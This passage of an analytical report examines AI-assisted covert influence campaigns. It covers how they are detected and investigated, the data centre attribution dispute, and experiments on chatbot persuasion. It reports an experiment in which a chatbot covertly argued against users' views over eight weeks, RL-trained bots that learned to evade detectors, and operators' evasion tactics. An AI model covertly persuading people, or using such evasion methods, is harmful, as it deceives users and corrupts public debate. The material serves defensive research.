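The full system's false positives would also matter more on a real platform. Its scores on Fox8-23 imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of 228 people, or 1.8%. At that rate, if one account in 1,000 were AI-run, only about 5% of the accounts it flagged would be AI-run.

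A better test uses data from a source the detector has never seen. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained detectors on 13 older data sets and tested them on two newer ones. One of the newer sets appears to contain the same AI-run network as Fox8-23. On that set, four traditional methods scored between 23 and 36 out of 100, where the score is the average of the F1 scores for bots and for humans.

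Qiao and colleagues did much better with a system they trained to ignore clues about which data set an account came from. It classified 96.4% of accounts correctly on the AI-run network, but only 79.8% on the other new data set. So detectors can work on new networks, but a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on another. The comparison did not include TRACE-Bot.

A small experiment gives similar evidence. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) found that pre-trained detectors were right only 39% to 56% of the time on a new campaign, and improved after training on accounts from that campaign. The low accuracy was partly because these bots had learned to avoid detection.

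Bot detectors have long performed better on tests than against evasive bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2019 to 2024, cites one study with detection accuracy above 98% and another in which up to 29.6% of AI-enhanced bots escaped detection.

### The dispute over whether detection still works

Schroeder and colleagues predict that AI swarms will escape detection because their accounts could be so varied. Agents could use different pictures, slang and posting rhythms, and operators could train them to imitate the statistical patterns of a real grassroots movement. The article still recommends constant monitoring, because detection can make campaigns more expensive even if it cannot stop them all.

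Meta is more optimistic about current methods. It says it identified the networks that used AI in its August 2026 report through their behaviour, technical indicators and the connections between accounts. It considers these signals hard to hide completely, though it calls the defenders' advantage "likely not indefinite".

Two of Meta's cases show why better writing may not be enough to avoid detection. An Iranian network aimed at African countries disguised its internet addresses and used separate devices to avoid links between its accounts, but Meta still found it. A Russian network prepared Facebook pages months before the Hungarian election, then renamed them all at the same time. Using AI to vary the posts on such pages would not hide that they were renamed together. Meta does not say which signal exposed either network.

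The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different evidence. TeleTwin supports the warning about public posts, at least for copied text, links and timing, but it also found that a campaign that repeats itself often can be detected by the meaning of its posts. It did not test the private records that Meta partly relies on. AI agents also may not behave independently. Di Marco and colleagues cite evidence that agents without human direction can produce coordination patterns similar to those of real campaigns, so detectors would still have patterns to find.

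Operators seem to be making their accounts look more human. Two Six Technologies found that by 2026 more of the inauthentic pro-Russian accounts on X fell silent for a long stretch each day, as if asleep. Its detectors still recognised inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts, with an average precision of 86% and recall of 83%. But the company left out accounts that post only about another country's politics without mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China, and a campaign posing as local citizens would use accounts like these.

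### Why caught networks cannot settle it

Meta's record shows that its methods can find networks that use AI, but not what share of them it finds, because networks that escape detection don't appear in its reports. Suppose a platform finds nine networks in six months, all through behavioural and technical signals. Its report would look the same whether there were ten networks in total and it found 90% of them, or 100 and it found 9%.

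A change in the number of networks found would be just as hard to interpret. A fall could mean that fewer people were running campaigns or that more of them were avoiding detection. Meta's report describes no swarms, but this does not show that swarms exist undetected, since there may have been none.

Evidence from outside the platform would help estimate what share of networks it finds. If leaks, journalists and AI providers' records exposed 20 networks, and the platform had already found 15 of them, it would probably be finding about three quarters of networks like those. The estimate would be too high if careless networks were easier for everyone to find, or if the platform had learned of some of the 15 from the same sources.

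IntelEye admitted to creating agent-run accounts, and Meta removed most of them. This is one such check, but it covers a single campaign, and the firm may not have tried as hard to hide as a government would.

Platforms could also repeat the TeleTwin test on private copies of their own data, adding invented accounts with realistic logins, devices and payments. They would not have to deceive real users, and they would know how many of the invented accounts their systems had missed. Outside researchers cannot run this test without access to the platforms' data.

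## How investigators expose and remove a network

After a detector lists suspicious accounts, investigators have to work out whether they belong to one campaign, who runs it and what to do about it. Small teams inside social platforms and AI providers do most of this work, with help from journalists, academics and each other. The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that promoted Russian views, is a useful case because OpenAI and Meta investigated it from different starting points and both published their findings in August 2026.

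### The first lead

Some cases begin with an automated flag. Anthropic trains its systems to detect the tasks involved in building a campaign, such as choosing targets and writing material, and these systems exposed the platform aimed at Malaysia. Other cases begin with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic, and the Kenyan case started when OpenAI warned Anthropic about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban.

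The Burke case began with a batch of AI-written social media posts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The people requesting the posts wrote to ChatGPT in Russian. Because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, they connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They asked for most of the posts in English and told the model to remove any sign that a Russian had written them.

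Hiding the writer's nationality in posts that promote a supposedly Israeli institute is much harder to explain innocently than using a VPN and asking for help with English, which a Russian dissident might also do.

### From a few accounts to a network

Investigators next look for links between the first accounts and others. OpenAI found the generated posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from apparently ordinary users who posted little except its articles. The institute's Substack account also replied to real users, usually asking them to follow its channel, the sort of small first request that recruiters make.

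The case grew to include a second operator, who had ChatGPT design logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. Some of the channels shared the institute's posts. Outsiders could have noticed the shared posts, but only OpenAI could see that one customer had requested all the logos.

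Investigators had to use older methods on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles credited to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, about migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry, who shares a first name with one of the real authors. Another called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its three parties. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages, so somebody had probably put a Slavic text through translation software. None of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models, so the company's investigators would have missed most of the deception if they had looked only at their own records.

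Meta then reviewed information from OpenAI and removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 pages and 8 Instagram accounts. It found details that OpenAI's report doesn't mention, including advertisements paid for in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. The operators had also placed papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites, where Meta can't remove them.

An investigation can wrongly include people who aren't part of the network. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, but that doesn't show that either had agreed to appear there. Investigators therefore need a stronger link than a shared name or article before they treat somebody as part of the network.

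### How far attribution goes

Investigators find it easier to identify the country an operation comes from than the people running it, and hardest to identify who is paying for it. OpenAI judged that the ChatGPT accounts very likely originated in Russia, and Meta found links to people there. Neither company named an organisation or a client.

Meta and OpenAI also describe the institute differently. Meta says the operators fabricated it. OpenAI found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators. OpenAI's account is safer to rely on because those people could have been partners, paid representatives or victims of the same deception.

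AI providers sometimes get unusually direct evidence because customers tell the model about their jobs. The Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation, and their documents carried official footers. Anthropic checked these details against public sources, which was necessary because people can exaggerate their importance to a chatbot.

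Technical evidence can identify an operator without identifying the client. The French agency LKM's news sites shared a deployment identifier, a label that tied them all to one account, but it did not show who was paying for the articles.

### Removal and shared indicators

A platform usually removes a network's accounts, pages and advertisements together, because removing a few at a time would warn the operators. An AI provider bans the accounts that used its model, and Anthropic often bans the organisation behind them as well. Neither platforms nor AI providers can take down websites they do not host.

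Investigators can help other companies act by sharing indicators, which are traces such as web addresses, account names and technical identifiers. Meta publishes indicators in a public repository, and Anthropic published a sample of LKM's websites along with the identifier those sites had in common. A list of addresses won't cover sites the operator registers later, but a common identifier or a distinctive way of working may help investigators find them. Anthropic therefore also builds detectors around operators' habits, as it did for the Bangladeshi operator with 29 accounts, whom it expects to try again.

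Sharing also gives a better picture of an operation's reach. The Burke network had only a few hundred followers on Facebook and Instagram when Meta removed it. OpenAI likewise found that the network's typical posts drew few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, mainly because of signs that it had reached some real people on several platforms. Someone who read only Meta's report would have thought it reached almost no one. The Telegram figures may be inflated, though, because follower counts can include fake accounts.

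### What each investigator can see

| Investigator | Sees best | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Social platform | Logins, payments, page managers and activity on its own service | The planning, and most of what the operators do elsewhere |
| AI provider | Instructions, drafts, code and uploaded documents, often before publication | Who posts the material, who reads it, and work done with other models |
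| Outside researcher | Public posts on many services, websites, company records and local context | Logins, payments and posts that a platform removed before anyone saved them |

An AI provider can see the messages its model drafts, but not who posts them. A political party might ask a model for 50 versions of a message so that 50 volunteers can post them openly, and that request could look much like the Kenyan operator's. The deception is in who posts the messages and what they pretend to be. A provider that acts on drafts alone will sometimes ban an honest consultant, so it needs to find the published posts or other evidence of false identities.

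Early detection also makes it hard to measure how much a ban achieved. Anthropic says it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience. Most influence operations never attract an audience, so some of these would probably have failed even without a ban.

Providers lose sight of an operation when its operators switch models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. CyberScoop wrote that the group had probably used another model to prepare the campaign.

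OpenAI learned about the campaign only because the user came back for help with paperwork. If an operator also did the paperwork on a downloadable model, an AI provider would have nothing to find. A platform would still have its records of logins and payments. Investigators would mainly lose early warning, along with the plans and work reports that help explain what a network is for.

### Doppelganger's returns

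Doppelganger shows why investigators keep watching a network after a takedown. Meta first reported the operation in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. The US Justice Department later also linked the operation's early infrastructure to ANO Dialog. The operation keeps creating websites that imitate media outlets and tries to spread its material on as many services as it can.

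In late January 2026, the network's daily activity on Meta's platforms stopped for more than a month. It returned in March with the same kind of advertisement, now aimed at Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May it resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel. Meta does not explain the pause. Successful enforcement could have caused it, but so could a late payment or a change of orders.

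Meanwhile, the groups behind Doppelganger started smaller campaigns with different methods. One of the Social Design Agency's networks had 21 accounts and pages that promoted fake local news brands in Ukraine and the European Union. About 1,300 accounts followed its pages. Its ads sent readers through a chain of web addresses to a final page that was restricted to certain countries. Meta had documented both tactics in 2023 and 2024.

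ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm ran a larger network of 144 accounts, pages and groups that combined propaganda with opinion polls. The network asked leading questions in the polls, then advertised the answers as if they were reliable statistics. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, had already exposed the invented research institute that supposedly ran the Moldovan polls. In the United States, the network promoted favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, while surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively. Meta connected ANO Dialog's work to Doppelganger partly because both had used the same contractor.

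Individual operators return too. Another Russian network that Meta removed in 2026 involved people whom investigators had suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, which closed in 2023. It also overlapped with a network that Meta had linked to staged street stunts in France and Germany.

Meta argues that steady pressure forces operators to keep changing, which makes their campaigns worse and reduces their reach. The small followings of some offshoots fit this account. But ANO Dialog's Armenian personas, with matching photographs and videos, were more elaborate than Doppelganger's usual advertisements, so pressure may also push operators towards better methods. Meta itself says that disruption moves threats around and rarely eliminates them. A fairer test of enforcement would measure how long each new network survives, how many people see it before it is removed, and how much it costs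 to replace.

### The dispute over American data centres

Exposing a foreign network can become part of a political argument. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. The operators of one group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted them on X, next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI concluded that the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments.

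Besides writing about electricity, the same team tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad and posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage a YouTuber's criticism of the United States. Its work reports described plans for long-lasting, believable accounts and for backups in case platforms removed them.

The second group OpenAI identified, "Tech and Tariffs", mocked American trade policy. It was also linked to X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI rated this activity Category 1 and found little engagement with either group's posts.

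On 27 August, X made a much larger claim when it said it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, including 200 that posted about American AI and energy policy. Those 200 were only 0.1% of the total, but the announcement led to headlines such as Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, co-director of a Clemson University centre that studies online disinformation, looked for the accounts. He took an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", from screenshots that X had published and searched for it in Clemson's archive of suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts whose posts had received no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill called the episode a "non-story".

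Linvill's search found 59 accounts, less than a third of the 200, and would have missed any that never used the hashtag. Zero engagement also doesn't prove that nobody saw the posts, although Linvill said no real people had. The search is still the best public evidence about the network's audience, since X named no accounts. By the time of Stan's article, X's announcement had 3.2 million views, almost certainly far more than the posts Linvill found.

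The two companies may have been describing the same posts. OpenAI's report shows "capacityauction" among the hashtags that the first group it describes used on X, and OpenAI dated that activity to the previous winter. If the posts were the same, the June and August announcements are a single piece of evidence.

### Why companies with a stake need checking

Both companies benefit from new data centres. Elon Musk, who owns X, has AI businesses that need them, and OpenAI uses them to train and run its models. Others in the industry had already been blaming China. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported in early June that pro-AI groups were tracking what they believed were bot-driven messages from China and its allies.

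A financial interest does not make a finding false, and OpenAI's conclusion did little to help the industry. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and now leads threat investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that the operation was trying to interfere in it, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). But a company can identify fake accounts correctly and still choose which cases to publicise and whether to mention that the accounts had no audience. Outside researchers can correct a misleading impression only if they can examine the posts. Linvill was able to do so because X's screenshots happened to include a searchable hashtag and Clemson had kept the data.

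Opposition to data centres is well documented. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans opposed building them in their communities, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a report by NPR. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August put opposition to local data centres at 61%, up 12 percentage points since February and March. A Harvard/MIT poll found only 32% opposed and 40% in favour, so the level depends on how and when pollsters ask. But a fake account on X can't enter a properly drawn survey sample, so it could affect the result only by persuading real people. Posts with no engagement are very unlikely to have persuaded a majority of the country.

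Foreign operators have good reason to choose disputes like this one, because real anger gives them material and an audience. Their presence is therefore weak evidence of how the anger arose. The bots that X identified amplified an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a real local news site. Even a critic of Beijing's role, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, called the opposition "otherwise organic".

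Some investors went on to accuse real people. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who was backing a huge data centre in Utah, said his staff had examined internet addresses and found two Chinese "cells" in the state. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a non-profit group, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy, which both denied it. NPR found that the non-profit's 2024 revenue was about $200,000, in line with the previous decade, which is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's talk of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders also cannot normally see the internet addresses behind other people's social media accounts. O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions.

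Linvill told Michigan Public that he could not rule out secret payments to influencers, which justifies looking at financial records. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Senator Tom Cotton wanted the Justice Department to investigate foreign manipulation of public opinion on data centers. Such an investigation would need to keep evidence about fake accounts separate from claims about residents who attend council meetings.

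### When real people have joined

A takedown becomes harder once a fake account has recruited genuine supporters. In July 2018 Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts, including a page called Resisters that had created an event to oppose a white nationalist rally in Washington. Five legitimate pages had agreed to co-host the event. About 2,600 people had said they were interested and more than 600 that they would attend. Facebook disabled the event, contacted the other hosts and said it would inform those users.

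Local activists were angry, because they had been planning a protest of their own and lost a page they were using to organise it. The protest went ahead, and the counter-protesters far outnumbered the white nationalists. Facebook had good grounds for removing the fake hosts, but it could have transferred the event to the real ones, with a notice about who had created it.

Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour applies only to networks that use false identities, so it does not cover people who organise under their own names. In 2021, after failing to deal with "Stop the Steal", Meta introduced separate rules for networks of mainly authentic accounts.

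| Conduct | What the rule covers | Early case |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated social harm | Groups that organise to break Facebook's rules repeatedly and cause harm on or off the platform | Fewer than 150 accounts and groups linked to Querdenken, a German movement against Covid restrictions |
| Brigading | People who work together to harass or silence someone with mass comments or posts | An anti-vaccination network in Italy and France that targeted doctors and journalists |
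| Mass reporting | People who file coordinated false complaints to get an account or post removed | A network in Vietnam that reported activists and critics of the government |

The last two cases involved both real accounts and duplicate or fake ones. In the first, Facebook said it was banning only the accounts and groups involved in the repeated violations, not all Querdenken content.

The rule against brigading is the hardest of these to apply fairly. If a union asks 1,000 members to comment on a minister's page, the minister may feel harassed, but the members are taking part in politics. So investigators have to examine what the organisers asked for and what people wrote. Meta focused on behaviour to avoid judging political speech, but avoiding it is much harder when all the accounts are real.

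People who joined a fake campaign in good faith have usually broken no rule, but a platform can at least tell them what happened. In early 2018 Twitter notified about 1.4 million people that they had followed or interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts, or otherwise come into contact with their material. Such notices let participants reconsider their involvement and decide for themselves what to do.

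Platforms can also step in before people join. When users of Facebook, Instagram or Threads search for certain terms linked to the Yahoo Boys, online fraudsters based mainly in Nigeria, Meta now blocks the results, explains that the term is associated with harm, and offers a conversation with an AI chatbot run by a separate organisation, Mythos Labs. The chatbot answers questions in languages that include Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. Meta expects a conversation to change behaviour more often than a static warning that people click past. To test this, it would have to compare what users did after talking to the chatbot with what they did after seeing a warning.

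The company has tried something similar after removing terrorist networks. It sent messages, written with local organisations, to about 130,000 younger users in Pakistan and 20,000 in Colombia who were connected to the removed accounts. These methods suit groups whose purpose is crime or violence. If a platform redirected people who searched for a lawful protest because a foreign network had also promoted it, the platform would suppress the protest.

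### Lost research capacity and the charge of censorship

Outside checks like Linvill's used to be more common. Renée DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) writes that platforms often gave researchers the removed posts. The researchers then examined who the accounts had imitated, whether the evidence supported the platform's attribution and whether the posts had attracted any attention. Some of the operations they studied had links to the American military.

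One of the last large releases came on 26 October 2022, when Twitter shared posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at the American midterm elections. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84% had received no likes, while the most successful drew 31,303 engagements. Without releasing the full data, a company could have given a misleading impression by publicising only the total or only the most successful tweet. Musk bought Twitter the next day. DiResta describes X's August announcement as its first public takedown in years.

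The American government has also withdrawn from much of this work. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the office that replaced it and disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force.

Supporters of these closures say the work had become a way to censor Americans. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, has accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The alleged proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that DiResta helped run and that reported posts to platforms. The worry is reasonable because a platform may feel pressure to remove a post that a government office has complained about, even if the office never asks for its removal, and the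 post's author may never find out.

DiResta replies that the centre sent the partnership only 15 relevant tips, 13 of them about foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth passing on, and no tip included a request for anyone's removal. Platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of what the partnership sent. DiResta is defending her own work, but she links to the full documents so readers can check her claims.

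Her figures are stronger evidence against the accusation about this one office than against the wider complaint. The partnership also reported posts by Americans, and its own 2021 review found that platforms had labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of the links it sent them. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the people suing over government pressure on platforms lacked standing, which means they had not shown the kind of injury that would let them bring the case. The Court therefore did not settle the constitutional question.

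The charge of censorship is much weaker against research on networks that a platform has already removed. Researchers who receive an archive of deleted posts have no part in the decision to delete them, and may find that the platform was wrong to do so. A government or university that no longer wants to report live posts could still support this research.

### Data access in the European Union

American platforms shared their takedown data voluntarily, so they were free to stop. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers some access to data. Under Article 40, qualifying researchers can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and engagement counts, in a form they can analyse. Researchers at non-profit groups can qualify, as well as those at universities.

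Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator vets each application and sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

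This could let outsiders test how a platform linked a network's accounts. But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. A study of the Burke network, which Meta says focused mainly on France, would have a good chance of qualifying, but a request to check X's claims about American energy policy probably would not qualify.

The European Commission has begun enforcing researchers' right to access data, starting with public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome for researchers. In December it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstacles to researchers' access. Applications also take time, and a platform may delete a removed network's posts before a researcher can obtain them. Requiring platforms to preserve takedown data would make the right more useful.

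Lawmakers wrote these provisions for platforms and search engines, and they provide no comparable access to an AI provider's records of what its customers asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic still decide how much of that evidence outsiders can examine.

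## Whether these campaigns change what people believe

A complete record of a removed network's posts would show what it published and who responded, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. A campaign changes beliefs only if its messages are persuasive, they reach people who are open to persuasion, and the effect lasts long enough to matter. Experiments show that AI is good at persuading people who have agreed to listen. Real campaigns have to find such people first, and there is much less evidence that they do.

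### People who have agreed to listen

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of political persuasion by chatbots so far. British adults discussed a political position with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The three experiments included 76,977 participants in total and covered 19 language models and 707 positions.

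GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 percentage points in conversation, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message it wrote. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues found effects of 10.5 points in conversation and 6.9 points for a message. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. People on social media may be less patient than those who signed up for a paid study.

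The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. That instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values moved opinion less than the simple instruction did, and personalisation added less than half a point.

Models made more mistakes when they gave more information. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, though. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. A campaign can therefore get most of the persuasive effect from claims that are true but one-sided, which fact-checkers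 have little reason to flag.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining every technique that made it more persuasive would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. They also made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. AI providers cannot monitor downloadable models like this one.

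Opinions of candidates are harder to move, at least in the United States. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. They estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

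In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, in an experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans probably had firmer opinions about Trump and Harris than about psychedelics. In every country, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to the facts.

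Lin and colleagues' chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at making supporters more enthusiastic. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a similar pattern, in which conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy made people less confident in their views but never more confident. This matters for mobilisation because campaigns usually start with people who already agree with them. But strong supporters are already near the top of the scale, so these experiments may fail to detect some increase in their commitment.

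*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group of experts that included four world debating champions.

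Hiding the use of AI may add little to a campaign's persuasiveness. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points whether the label credited AI or a human expert. Revealing the sponsor may still hurt a campaign, since readers who don't mind that software wrote an argument may object to learning that a foreign government ordered it.

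### Eight weeks of covert argument

Nearly all of these experiments present the message directly to participants. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure" and note that most research on AI persuasion relies on it. These experiments measure how readily people accept a message they have received, but a real campaign must also get people to receive it.

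Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks, and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

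In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation, such as after a question about jobs. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else discussed something unrelated.

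| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a five-point opinion scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

All the shifts are in the direction the chatbot argued for. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers usually vary, so it can be used to compare studies that use different scales.

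The covert effect on the opinion scale was barely statistically significant, and the 1-point change in support could easily be zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing.

### Why the covert effect was so small

The two models that ran the platform could persuade people about basic income. In a separate experiment, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

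Many people never encountered the covert argument. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation that touched on basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news stories and suggested topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60% by the end, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. People seldom raise politics with chatbots. In late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

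After adjusting for people who never received the argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those who did. That is twice the original figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The covert messages were also short. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The third of people whose usual topics offered the most openings to mention basic income had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

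Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert mention might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the argument within 24 hours of that survey, the estimated effect on those who received it was 0.14 standard deviations.

The tenfold gap breaks down roughly into a factor of 2 from missed messages (0.068 ÷ 0.034), another 2 from delay (0.14 ÷ 0.068), and about 2.6 from weaker messages (0.36 ÷ 0.14). The last two factors are uncertain because people who had recently opened a message made up only 24% of the final sample and may have differed from the others. Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal.

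The experiment resembles an AI company secretly steering its own chatbot more than it resembles a network of fake accounts, because the chatbot hid that it was trying to persuade anyone. A fake activist hides who is speaking but can argue openly for as long as the listener allows. Once someone is in a real conversation with such a persona, the result for open persuasion may be the better guide. Most fake accounts never get that far, because they have to attract strangers who can scroll past.

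### Who saw the Russian accounts

The best evidence about the audience of a real campaign concerns the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before and after the 2016 election and collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts those users followed.

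A small share of users accounted for most of the exposure to the Russian accounts' posts. Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million American users had at least one of these posts in their timelines during the eight months before the election. Most of the posts appeared there because an ordinary account the user followed had reposted them. In the study, 1% of users, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In any given week of the last month before the election, the typical user had none of these posts in their timeline.

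In that last month, the average user's timeline also contained far more posts from national news media (about 106 a day) and politicians (35) than from the Russian accounts (4).

Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. If the aim was to help Trump, the campaign mostly reached people who were likely to vote for him anyway, though that audience would have been more useful for organising a rally.

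Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in people's views on eight political issues, their perception of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) found a similar result in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, which studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter often. Over a month in late 2017, people who interacted with the Russian accounts showed no significant change in their ideology, which political accounts they followed, or their feelings about the other party. The people most likely to interact with the Russian accounts already followed mainly accounts from their own side.

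### What those studies could have missed

Both studies make a large effect unlikely, but neither could reliably detect a small one. For 17 of their 18 opinion measures, Eady and colleagues could rule out a link stronger than 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is about six times the effect of the covert chatbot, so the study could have missed an effect as small as the chatbot's.

The estimated effect on voting was a 0.18-point shift away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 points and Wisconsin by about 0.8, so the interval includes shifts toward him that could matter in a very close state. But it isn't evidence that such a shift happened, since the best estimate is in the opposite direction.

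Bail and colleagues had even less data for their main test, because only 44 people interacted with a Russian account for the first time between the two surveys. A simple comparison of those 44 people with the other 1,106 would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, though their statistical model may have been able to detect somewhat smaller ones. A longer comparison, with 213 people who had interacted with a Russian account, also found no effect, but it measured only where people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative.

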